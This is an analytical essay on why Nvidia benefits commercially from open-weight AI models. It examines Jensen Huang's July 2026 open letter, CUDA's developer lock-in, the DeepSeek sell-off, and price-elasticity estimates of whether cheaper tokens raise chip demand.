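# Nvidia's commercial stake in open-weight AI models and Jensen Huang's July 2026 open letter

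## The July 2026 letter, open-weight models and what Nvidia sells

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Its 25 signatories, including Nvidia, asked policymakers in Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on AI models that anyone can download. Nvidia makes the processors on which most AI models run, and wider use of free models could well increase its sales. That commercial interest may explain why Huang led the campaign himself.

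Accounts differ on who led the letter. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, described a coalition headed by both companies, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with shepherding it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also shared the letter. Huang introduced it only as "a letter @NVIDIA signed on why open models matter", according to iPhone in Canada's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s First X Post Hits Hard on Open-Source AI* (2026). He still chose to promote it from a new personal account, about a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a cheap and capable open-weight model. Three days before the post, he had bluntly stated a commercial motive, "Free AI should be great for chips", as quoted in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).

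### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small program that uses them. Training produces the numbers by adjusting them over huge quantities of text and other data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and sellers charge by the token. Training and inference both consist largely of simple arithmetic that a machine can do in parallel, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor that Nvidia first sold for video games.

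In Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), Huang told shareholders that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload. A developer trains a given model roughly once, but inference grows with every request, and recent "reasoning" models generate many intermediate tokens before they answer. Nvidia's sales therefore depend increasingly on how much people use AI, and somewhat less on how many companies build new models.

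Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or that of a licensed cloud company. The developers of an open-weight model publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call such models "open source", but to meet the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, a developer must also provide the code behind the weights and information about the training data. Combs made the same distinction in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*, writing that users can run and adapt an open-weight model, while the development process stays proprietary.

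### Who gets paid

Suppose a company wants a model to sort its customers' emails. If it chooses a closed model, it sends each email to the developer through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another) and pays the developer per token. The developer uses part of that payment to cover computing, which it usually rents from a cloud company that bought the chips, often from Nvidia. Nvidia's annual filing describes AI model makers using its hardware at cloud providers to develop and run their products.

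With an open-weight model, the company has more options. It can pay a hosting firm per token, rent servers by the hour and run the downloaded weights there, or buy its own servers. When reporting its annual results, Nvidia (2026) named Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI as hosting firms that run open models on its chips. Somebody still pays for processors in each case, but the model's developer may get nothing unless its license requires a fee or the customer also buys the developer's hosted service.

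The price of a token from a closed model covers the cost of the computing plus the developer's markup for research, training and profit. When several firms host the same downloadable file, none of them can charge much more than the computing cost for long, because a rival can offer the identical model. Nvidia's income comes from the computing cost, so it loses nothing on each token if open weights reduce the markup. If cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them, Nvidia sells more chips.

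The argument has at least three weak points. A closed lab spends part of *m* on training its next model, and that money also buys processors, so Nvidia has a stake in its customers' margins. An open model may also be cheap because it needs less computing per token, which lowers *c*, so Nvidia gains only if use rises by more than the cost falls. Finally, Nvidia benefits from the extra tokens only if they run on its hardware. Nvidia warned in its annual filing that if developers deploy open-source AI on competitors' platforms, "it could reduce demand for our products and services".

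### The text of the letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, as well as systems used by the U.S. military and federal agencies, and the letter says the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. The analogy is imperfect, because a programmer can rebuild a program from its source code, but someone who has only a model's weights can adapt the model without being able to reproduce it or check what went into it.

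The signatories also argue that startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced open-weight model without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They want organizations to keep the largest models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialized ones for everything else, which they expect to keep AI affordable as its use grows into "billions of everyday tasks". This is both a case for the public good and a forecast of very high AI use, which Nvidia has good reason to welcome because it sells processors.

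The signatories predict more competition among model developers and also "across cloud chips, applications, and services". Nvidia therefore signed a letter predicting more competition in its own main market, but this means little because the prediction commits nobody to anything. The signatories argue more concretely about customer control, saying that an organization that holds the weights can keep its data to itself, adapt the model, and avoid depending on a single provider.

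The signatories acknowledge that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control them after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that openness may improve security, because many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. Closed models, they say, can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few large providers creates single points of failure.

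This reply does not fully address the admission. When volunteers find a flaw in open-source software, users install the corrected version. A developer can likewise publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but every copy of the old one still works, including those held by people who prefer the less safe version. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed lab Anthropic, has pressed this objection, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Anthropic did not sign the letter.

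The signatories' three main requests are that policymakers expand access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared training assets (datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks), and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The request about restrictions drew the attention, but the one about computing is more closely tied to Nvidia's sales, because public money for AI computing would go largely to the sort of equipment the company sells. The signatories don't say how much should be spent or who should pay.

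Near the end of the letter, the signatories defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They call it a widely used technique and ask lawmakers not to confuse it with theft. They consider "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern, but one for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Willison found only this part of the letter surprising. It is also the least comfortable part for closed labs, some of which accuse Chinese developers of copying their models this way. The signatories don't mention China or the export controls that limit where Nvidia can sell its chips.

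### Nvidia's accounts and the five-layer picture

In fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, Nvidia took in $215.9 billion, 65% more than in the year before. Data centers accounted for $193.7 billion, or about 90%. Gaming, once the core of the company, brought in $16.0 billion, professional graphics $3.2 billion and the automotive business $2.3 billion. Nvidia sells some software licenses, but it does not report AI models as a separate market. Data centers' share of revenue has since grown. For the quarter that ended two days after Huang's post, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, with $89.0 billion from data centers.

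Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of its products, was 71.1% in fiscal 2026, down from 75.0% a year earlier. Nvidia attributed the fall to its move from selling smaller systems to complete data-center installations, and to a $4.5 billion charge on chips it could no longer freely export to China. Gross profit was still $153.5 billion, against $18.5 billion spent on research and development. At that margin, a 1% rise in sales would add about $1.5 billion in gross profit. An open letter costs almost nothing by comparison, so even a small expected increase in demand would justify it commercially.

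In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026) divided the AI industry into five layers, each built on the one before: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure here means land, power delivery, cooling, networking and the systems that join thousands of processors into one machine. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and a good deal from infrastructure, where its networking products alone brought in more than $31 billion in fiscal 2026. It also publishes its own open models.

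Huang said at the World Economic Forum in Davos earlier in 2026 that the economic benefit would eventually come in the top layer, applications, according to Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. Nvidia makes its money well before then, whether or not the applications become profitable, because somebody has to buy the chips first.

In the same essay, published in March 2026, four months before the letter, Huang wrote that every successful application "pulls on every layer beneath it", and that open models, once they reach the frontier, "activate demand across the entire stack". In economic terms, models and chips are complements, meaning that people use them together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. But the five-layer picture doesn't explain why Nvidia would favor open-weight models, since a successful closed model also raises demand for chips.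 If Nvidia has a commercial reason to defend open-weight models in particular, they must do something for it that closed models do not.

### Three possible interests and how to test them

Nvidia has three plausible commercial interests in open-weight models. The first is chip sales, since free models may increase the total use of AI by more than they reduce what closed labs spend on hardware. The second is its investment in its own open-weight models, chiefly the Nemotron family of language models, which restrictions on open weights could make less useful. The third is a broad customer base. Nvidia's position rests partly on the many outside developers who write for CUDA, its proprietary programming platform, and it depends less on a few closed labs and their cloud providers if thousands of organizations run their own models. These interests can overlap, and Huang may also believe what he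 signed.

Nvidia's statements to investors are better evidence than its statements to the public, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. Huang signed the annual filing, and shareholders are already suing the company over what it said about demand from cryptocurrency miners in 2017 and 2018. But a chief executive's letter to shareholders is partly a sales pitch and is likely to present almost any development as good for demand. The warnings in the filing deserve more weight, since Nvidia gains nothing by exaggerating them.

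Nvidia's spending is harder to fake than its stated opinions. In fiscal 2026 it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI model makers that use its products. But the money went to both closed and open labs, so the total alone doesn't show a preference. Actions that could hurt its business would be stronger evidence, such as supporting open models that run well on a competitor's chips or taking a public position that angers large customers. Supporting those models would count against a purely commercial explanation, but angering customers would be ambiguous, because a company may accept a quarrel with some customers to win others.

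Axios proposed that a company's source of revenue can help predict its position on open weights. Anthropic's absence from the letter fits, but OpenAI and Google, which offer mostly closed models, signed within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Because companies with such different interests signed the same text, a signature is weak evidence of any one company's motives. It is more useful to look at what Huang did beyond signing, and at the positions he took that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft did not.

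## 2006 to 2024: How CUDA made outside developers part of Nvidia's business

Nvidia was courting outside developers long before the debate over open-weight models. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, a platform for programming its GPUs to do work other than graphics. CUDA is free to download, but programs written with it need an Nvidia GPU unless someone adapts them to another chip. If that is still true, open-weight models could help Nvidia by leading more people to write software for its hardware.

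### Kernels, libraries and frameworks

To add two lists of a million numbers on an ordinary processor, a programmer writes a loop that goes through the pairs in order. In CUDA, the programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, that adds one pair, then tells the GPU to run a million copies of it, many thousands at a time. CUDA adds the necessary commands to existing languages such as C++, and Nvidia's compiler turns the code into instructions for Nvidia chips.

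A working kernel is fairly easy to write, but a fast one is hard because the programmer has to plan how data moves between the chip's small, fast memories and its large, slow one. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said algorithms for conventional processors ran poorly on GPUs, so Nvidia had to rewrite them, which produced speedups of 10 to 100 times.

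Most developers never do this work and instead call Nvidia's libraries, which are collections of ready-made kernels. The cuBLAS library multiplies matrices, cuDNN handles common neural-network operations, and NCCL moves data between GPUs. Nvidia (2025) counted more than 400 libraries, for uses ranging from genome sequencing to chip manufacturing. Nvidia reported in its 2026 annual filing that more than half of its engineers work on software.

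Frameworks sit above the libraries. Most AI researchers now use PyTorch, which began at Facebook. A researcher describes a model in a few lines of Python, and PyTorch picks a suitable kernel for each operation. Inference engines such as vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM are narrower tools for serving a finished model to many users at once.

Take the company that wants to sort its customers' emails. It downloads an open-weight model and rents a server with eight Nvidia GPUs.

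| Step | What happens | Nvidia-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The company fetches the weights and a short description of the model's structure | Usually none, though some developers publish weights in Nvidia's own number formats |
| Loading | An inference engine divides the weights among the GPUs | TensorRT-LLM works only on Nvidia GPUs; vLLM has versions for several makers' chips |
| Planning | PyTorch or the engine breaks the model into basic operations | Little |
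| Computing | Kernels carry out each operation | cuBLAS, cuDNN and custom CUDA kernels |
| Combining | The GPUs exchange partial results | NCCL and Nvidia's networking hardware |
| Execution | The driver passes instructions to the chips | Nvidia's driver and instruction set |
| Answering | The engine turns tokens into text and returns it | None |

The company has written no CUDA code. To move to chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, it could install the AMD version of vLLM, load the same weights and test whether the results and speed are good enough. Moving is expensive for organizations that have changed the middle steps, for example by writing their own kernels for an unusual model.

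### How the loop started

In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Huang described CUDA's growth as a loop. CUDA attracts developers, who create new algorithms, and some of these lead to breakthroughs that open new markets. Customers in those markets buy more GPUs, which enlarges the installed base (the machines in use that can run CUDA), and a larger base attracts more developers. The loop is hard to start because developers have little reason to write software for a platform that few people own.

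Nvidia began building a base of outside developers by putting CUDA on its GeForce gaming cards, whether or not buyers wanted it. Huang recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this raised the company's costs by 50% when its gross margin was 35%. On a card that sold for $100, costs would have risen from $65 to about $98, leaving almost no gross profit. He also said that Nvidia's market value fell from perhaps $7 billion to about $1.5 billion. These are rough recollections of a bet that paid off, and the 2008 financial crisis surely contributed to the fall in market value.

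The installed base came well before the developers. According to an Nvidia announcement carried by CGW (2008), the company had sold over 70 million CUDA-capable GPUs, and the compiler had been downloaded over 60,000 times, or roughly once for every 1,200 GPUs. Nvidia looked for users in universities, where its staff taught classes and wrote books. In June 2008, it named the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign its first CUDA Center of Excellence and gave it $500,000 for parallel computing (Nvidia, 2008).

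In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two GeForce cards. One of them, Alex Krizhevsky, had written its kernels in CUDA. Nvidia (2024) called AlexNet "the big bang of modern AI". It is the best single piece of evidence for Huang's loop, because outsiders with ordinary gaming hardware opened a market that Nvidia had not planned for.

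The revenue took longer to arrive. In fiscal 2017, a decade after CUDA's launch, Nvidia (2017) reported $830 million in data-center revenue and $4.1 billion in gaming revenue, out of a total of $6.9 billion. A company that judged CUDA by its direct return over five years would probably have dropped it. Huang has therefore already spent years giving developers something before the chip sales arrived, which makes it more plausible that he sees open models the same way.

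### Counting developers

Nvidia reported 2.5 million developers in its *GTC21 Jensen Huang Keynote* (2021), more than three million in its *2022 Annual Report* (2022) and four million in its *2023 Annual Report* (2023). Its later annual reviews gave nearly five million in 2024, over six million in 2025 and over 7.5 million in 2026.

The growth is real, but the developer counts are less reliable than they look. The 2023 report refers to developers "working with CUDA", while the 2026 filing counts people using CUDA "and our other software tools". The earlier figures also conflict. According to Nvidia's *Celebrating the 2 Million Innovators Changing the World*, the company took 13 years to register its first million developers, but according to the 2023 report, it took only 12 years to reach two million. Nvidia must have counted different people or started from different dates. The counts don't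 separate developers who write kernels from those who only use PyTorch, a difference that greatly affects how much they depend on Nvidia.

Data-center revenue has also grown much faster than the number of developers. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, it roughly quadrupled, from $47.5 billion to $193.7 billion, while the developer count rose by about half. Most of the added revenue came from existing kinds of customers buying far more chips. The loop may explain how Nvidia reached this position better than it explains last year's growth.

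### The cost of leaving

Suppose a university lab has to replace 64 Nvidia GPUs at $30,000 each, and a rival offers a chip that does the same work for $20,000. (The prices are invented.) The lab would save $640,000 on hardware. But porting and testing its software would take five engineers a year, at $200,000 each. That work would cost $1 million, so the lab would lose $360,000 by switching. It would need to replace more than 100 GPUs to come out ahead.

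If the rival's chip does only 80% as much work, the lab needs 80 of them, and the hardware saving shrinks to $320,000. The break-even point doubles to 200 chips. Each new model or generation of chips may also need more porting.

A hyperscaler that buys 100,000 chips, by contrast, saves $1 billion at the original prices. Even if its software is so complicated that porting costs $50 million, that is only $500 per chip, compared with more than $15,000 for the university. A startup with a few dozen GPUs is in much the same position as the university, and its engineers probably have more urgent work.

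Nvidia's largest customers are the ones best able to leave, which is a problem for Huang's account. In an April 2026 interview titled *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that five hyperscalers supply about 60% of Nvidia's revenue and can write their own kernels, whereas professors running experiments depend on CUDA. Huang answered that Nvidia's ecosystem was "ultimately its great treasure", because developers want their software to run on as many machines as possible.

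He gave a better answer later in the interview, which also appears in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*. He said most of the Nvidia chips that hyperscalers buy are rented to outside customers who have already built their software on Nvidia. If so, the porting costs of many small developers can keep a very large buyer on Nvidia hardware, because a cloud company has to offer what its customers can use. Patel replied that the biggest renters are labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can make other chips work. Huang rejected the premise but didn't provide a breakdown of who rents what, which is needed to judge the strength of his argument.

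### Why open weights matter to a chip platform

A company that uses a closed model through an API has no reason to care which chip runs the model, and the model's developer can switch hardware without the customer changing any code. Patel observed that Anthropic already runs mostly on custom AI chips from Google and Amazon. Developers who build on Anthropic's API add nothing to CUDA.

Developers who hold the weights can work much closer to the hardware. They can retrain the model on their own data, compress it to fit into less memory, or write a faster kernel for an operation that slows it down. They usually do this on the chips they already have, which are mostly Nvidia's. If they publish the result, the next user gets a faster model on the same hardware, and rival chipmakers have a little more to match. Nvidia wrote in its 2026 filing that customers can use its open models to "develop and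 run applications on our platform".

This gives Nvidia a reason to favor open-weight models specifically, unlike the general argument about cheap tokens and chip demand. But the effect is probably smaller than 7.5 million developers would suggest. Many users of open-weight models go through a hosting firm's API and don't work directly with the chip either. A minority of developers at hosting firms, research labs and projects such as vLLM do the low-level work. Closed labs also do plenty of it and occasionally publish it. Open weights also let engineers at AMD or Huawei tune a popular model for their own chips, which they can't do with a model they can't download.

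### The objection that CUDA is itself closed

Nvidia asks Washington to protect open models while it keeps control of CUDA. It distributes core libraries such as cuBLAS as compiled files without source code, and it alone decides how the platform develops. In the July letter, Huang recommends open weights partly because they free customers from dependence on a single provider. A critic could fairly ask why that argument doesn't also apply to CUDA.

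The best reply is that the signatories asked the government not to restrict publication, but didn't ask it to require publication, so OpenAI may keep its weights private and Nvidia may keep cuBLAS's source code private. Nvidia has also opened some of its software. TensorRT-LLM is open source, and Nvidia added support for OpenCL, a programming interface that works on several makers' chips, according to an announcement carried by TweakTown. Open code isn't necessarily portable, though, and TensorRT-LLM still needs an Nvidia GPU to run, even though anyone can read its code.

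The reply shows that Nvidia isn't contradicting itself, but it doesn't weaken the commercial explanation. A chip company that cared only about profit would open about the same things and keep about the same things closed.

### How far portable tools had loosened the tie by 2026

AMD offers ROCm, a largely open-source counterpart to CUDA. Its programming interface is so similar to CUDA's that conversion tools can translate much existing code automatically, and the AMD version of PyTorch accepts commands that refer to the chip as "cuda". Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write kernels in a form of Python and compile them for either company's GPUs. Huang told Patel that Nvidia contributes "enormously to Triton". Triton makes it easier to leave Nvidia, but developers would use it anyway, and Nvidia presumably wants their kernels to run best on its own chips.

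Code that runs on a rival chip may still run slowly. Huang compared Nvidia's GPUs to Formula 1 cars, which most people could drive at moderate speed but few could push to the limit. He said Nvidia engineers working inside AI labs often make a lab's software two or three times as fast. Huang has a commercial interest in this claim and named no lab, but if it is roughly right, the best-funded customers still benefit greatly from working closely with Nvidia.

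AI may do more than any programming language to lower the cost of leaving. A kernel's correctness and speed are easy to check, so Patel argued that AI should become very good at writing kernels, leaving customers free to choose chips on price and performance. Huang replied that Nvidia already uses a great deal of AI to write its own kernels and expects customers to need its engineers for quite some time. But AI can lower customers' porting costs even if Nvidia uses it too. If AI cut the university's bill from $1 million to $200,000, the break-even point at the original prices would fall from 100 chips to 20, and the lab would switch.

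By 2026, the tie to CUDA was probably weakest for teams serving a standard model through vLLM and strongest for small groups writing new kernels for research. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, doubts that CUDA was ever the main barrier. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the largest gains come from designing the model, the kernels and the chip together. His example is the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek, which shaped its model's "experts" (sub-networks, only a few of which process each token) to suit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. Google's TPUs struggle to run the model. If Patel is right, Nvidia benefits when the developer of a popular open-weight model designs it around Nvidia chips, even if nobody who downloads it writes any CUDA code.

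## January 2025: DeepSeek and the argument that cheaper models sell more chips

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu noted in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) that its prices were roughly a tenth of those of established rivals. DeepSeek had said the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million. On Monday 27 January, as investors reacted to DeepSeek, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value. The Edge Singapore called this the largest one-day loss in U.S. stock-market history, more than double the previous record of about $279 billion. Huang's fortune fell by $20.1 billion, to $101 billion, according to Berger (2025).

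Investors doubted that technology companies needed all the AI infrastructure they were paying for, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). If DeepSeek could build and run a good model with few chips, perhaps others could too. Competition was another worry. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) described the model as a possible threat to U.S. dominance, and a lab that loses its lead may also lose the income that pays for its chips. These fears are separate because efficiency and openness don't always go together.

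Nvidia replied the same day by praising R1 as an "excellent AI advancement and a perfect example of Test Time Scaling". Test-time scaling means letting a model use more computing on each answer, as reasoning models do, so the praise was also an argument for buying more chips. Huang made that argument openly on Nvidia's earnings call a month later, when he said that reasoning models could use 100 times as much computing. But that argument has little to do with price or openness, because closed reasoning models also generate extra tokens.

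By January 2026 Huang was treating R1 as good news for the whole industry. In his keynote at CES, the Las Vegas technology show, he said it had "activated literally this entire movement" of open models, according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. When Nvidia's shares fell again over Kimi K3 that July, he told Axios that the market had "misunderstood the impact of DeepSeek the first time". By then he was arguing that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, which increases demand for chips.

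### The theory of complements

Huang treats AI models and chips as complements, meaning that cheaper models increase demand for chips. In his 2002 blog post *Strategy Letter V*, the programmer Joel Spolsky gave the example of cheap flights to Miami, which fill the city's hotels. *Laws of Tech*, a history of the strategy of making a product's complements cheaper, says he probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

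Spolsky turned the theory into business advice, writing that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A product becomes a commodity when many sellers offer versions that buyers can't tell apart, which pushes its price down to the lowest level the sellers can sustain. He used this idea to explain why large public companies were paying programmers to write free software. Sun and Hewlett-Packard sold computers, so they funded a free desktop for Linux. Transmeta, which made processors, hired Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, to keep working on the operating system.

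Nvidia may not belong on this list, because it sells hardware and Spolsky thought it "incredibly hard for hardware to commoditize software". One of his examples was the video chip, which was then Nvidia's main business. Microsoft could use DirectX, a library that let the same game run on different makers' chips, to make video chips interchangeable. The chipmakers couldn't do the same to games, because someone who wants to play Halo won't accept another game instead. Whether Nvidia can gain from commoditizing AI models therefore depends partly on whether customers will accept one model in place of another.

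Open weights solve part of this problem, because any number of firms can sell access to the same model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every developer. They counted 90 firms hosting models there in December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024, and more than 20 hosts for some open models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Hosts still charged quite different prices for the same open model, so competition had not pushed all prices down to the cost of computing.

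Analysts have applied the theory to Nvidia. theCUBE Research's *Jensen Just Made the Ammunition Free* argued that open weights commoditize "the one layer NVIDIA doesn't sell", and described Huang's support as structural rather than ideological. The article discloses that its author's firm helps organizations run downloaded models. The Motley Fool, which owns Nvidia shares, similarly argued in *Jensen Huang's Push for Open-Weight AI Models Is Really a Bet* that Nvidia gains more from wide adoption than from any one model's success. It also warned that very efficient open models might do more with less computing. Neither article estimated how much usage would have to grow to offset that.

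### Cheaper because of the markup, or because of the hardware

An open-weight model may be cheap because competition among hosts has reduced their markup, or because the model runs on less hardware per token. In the first case, any increase in use raises spending on chips. In the second, chip spending rises only if use grows faster than efficiency. Economists call that outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

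How much use grows depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose this elasticity, *ε*, stays constant. If the price falls by a factor of *f*, use grows by a factor of *f* to the power *ε*. If hardware per token falls by a factor of *g*, chip spending changes by:

*f*^*ε* ÷ *g*

Chip spending therefore rises only if *ε* is greater than ln *g* ÷ ln *f*. When a lower markup accounts for the whole price cut, *g* is 1, and any elasticity above zero raises chip spending. When hardware per token falls as much as the price does, *g* equals *f*, and the elasticity must exceed 1.

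R1 had alarmed investors largely because it seemed to need so little hardware, while the July 2026 letter was about whether developers may publish weights at all. Huang could therefore be wrong that cheaper models sell more chips and still be right that open weights are good for Nvidia.

### An illustration with July 2026 prices

In July 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and Kimi K3 cost $15, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Switching to Kimi K3 would cut a customer's price per output token by a factor of 3.3. The table illustrates how chip spending would then change under three possible elasticities, but it is not a forecast.

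| Elasticity | Growth in token use (and in chip spending, if hardware per token is unchanged) | Chip spending if hardware per token halves | Chip spending if hardware per token falls to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 0.9 times | 0.4 times |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | 0.7 times |
| 1.5 | 6.1 times | 3.0 times | 1.2 times |

If the hardware needed per token halves, Nvidia breaks even at an elasticity of about 0.58. If it falls to a fifth, the break-even elasticity rises to about 1.34, because the efficiency gain is larger than the price cut customers see.

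Suppose computing costs $10 per million tokens for both models (an invented figure). A customer who buys a million tokens of Fable 5 pays $50, of which $10 covers computing. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same customer buys 1.8 million tokens of K3 for about $27, of which about $18 covers computing. The customer's bill falls by almost half, while spending on computing rises by more than 80%. The model seller is left with about $9 instead of $40, and a closed lab might have spent some of that $40 on chips for its next model.

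The calculation leaves out that loss and ignores input tokens, which sellers price separately. It also generously assumes that everyone pays list prices, chip prices stay the same, and all the computing runs on Nvidia hardware. It assumes the elasticity holds across a 70% price cut, which is far larger than the price changes economists usually study. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the two models use the same number of tokens to do the same work. If K3 needed twice as many tokens to finish a job, its real price advantage would shrink from 3.3 times to 1.7.

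List prices also don't show how much of the gap comes from a lower markup, but they do limit what a developer can spend on computing without losing money. For DeepSeek V4, that limit was its price of 87 cents per million output tokens. If Fable 5 needs several dollars' worth of computing for the same number of tokens, much of the price difference between the two models must come from cheaper computing, which is the less favorable case for Nvidia.

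### How use responds to price

The example depends on the elasticity of total demand for AI, but economists have mostly measured narrower things. Demirer and colleagues compared firms that hosted the same open model on the same day, which holds model quality constant. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, so a host with a 1% lower price handled about 1.1% more tokens.

The figure should be well above the elasticity for AI use as a whole, because customers can move very easily between hosts of an identical model. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since the software chooses the host for many requests, partly by price. A figure above 1 is therefore weaker support for Huang than it first appears. Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run, but they left the longer run open because firms take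 time to decide what to do with cheaper AI.

They test for a Jevons effect on the assumption that the price equals the cost of computing, with no markup. That test suits an efficiency gain but is too strict for a fall in the markup, because chip spending then rises at any elasticity above zero. Their result therefore counts against Huang's argument about DeepSeek's efficiency much more than against his argument about open weights.

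Zhang and colleagues compared different models instead, and found an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median model version. At that level, token use in the K3 example would rise to 2.3 times its earlier level, and chip spending would rise by about 16% if hardware per token halved. The true elasticity for a single version may be higher, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 could also make more money by raising its price, so it would be odd for sellers to leave prices there. But part of the measured response is customers switching from one model to another, which adds nothing to total use.

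Estimates for cloud computing, a related market, fall in a similar range. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early public cloud in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 for groups of virtual machines in a more recent study, and about 0.5 in another. These studies measured demand for rented servers, and demand for AI may well be different. OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token study, *State of AI* (2026), described overall demand for tokens as inelastic (an elasticity below 1). It also found some evidence of a Jevons effect among cheap, fast models, which people began using for many more tasks.

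An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 therefore seems a reasonable guess for the short run, though the evidence for it is weak. In that range, removing a markup clearly helps Nvidia, while halving the hardware needed per token could leave its sales slightly lower or considerably higher.

### Lower prices and the growth in use

Over a longer period, the figures seem to support Huang's argument much better. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI capability fell by about 70% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Over the same period, OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion, a more than 13,000-fold increase.

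Falling prices can't plausibly explain most of that. A 70% annual decline over those 32 months makes a given level of capability about 25 times cheaper, so the elasticity would have to be nearly 3, far above the published estimates. OpenRouter was also a young company gaining customers, and models became good enough for work they could not do before, such as long programming tasks. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because many moved to better models instead of taking the full saving.

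Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost entirely at the expense of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, total use grew along with it, and other models did not visibly lose traffic. This is decent evidence that cheap models can create new demand, although other things may have changed in the same weeks. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a closed model, so its release supports Huang's claim about low prices without showing that a model must be open to have this effect.

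Huang has also described growth in AI that could offset efficiency gains. At a press session during CES in January 2026, he said that models were growing tenfold in size every year and that the number of tokens was growing fivefold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang discusses the economics of inference, power delivery, and more*. If developers use each efficiency gain to build a larger model, the hardware needed per token might not fall. Model size is an imperfect guide to hardware needs, though, because models like DeepSeek's use only some of their parameters for each token.

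### One token in four

Huang said at the same press session that "one out of every four tokens generated today are open models". The claim seems to have first appeared there, and The Motley Fool was still repeating it in August 2026. Huang did not name a source. A month earlier, in December 2025, Demirer and colleagues had put open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens at 25%, but it isn't clear that Huang was using their data.

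If he was, the figure depended heavily on the month. By their count, the open share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as xAI's cheap closed coding model became popular. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found an average of about 20%, also on OpenRouter. In mid-2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported an open-weight share of 69.1% for the latest week, counting only traffic that OpenRouter attributes to a named model. That is only one week of data, but "one in four" was probably out of date on OpenRouter by the July letter.

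OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that it handled just under 1% of all inference, and its customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models. Its data exclude ChatGPT and other consumer products that run on closed models, so they may overstate the open share. They also exclude companies that run open models on their own servers, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody outside the industry knows with much confidence which omission is larger.

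Open models' share of tokens is a better measure of their importance to Nvidia than their share of revenue. Closed models earned over 95% of the revenue that passed through OpenRouter in Nagle and Yue's data, largely because they cost about six times as much per token, so revenue share understates how much open models matter to a chip company. Token share probably overstates it, because many open models are small and a token from a small model needs less hardware. The right measure would be open models' share of computing time, which none of these studies measured.

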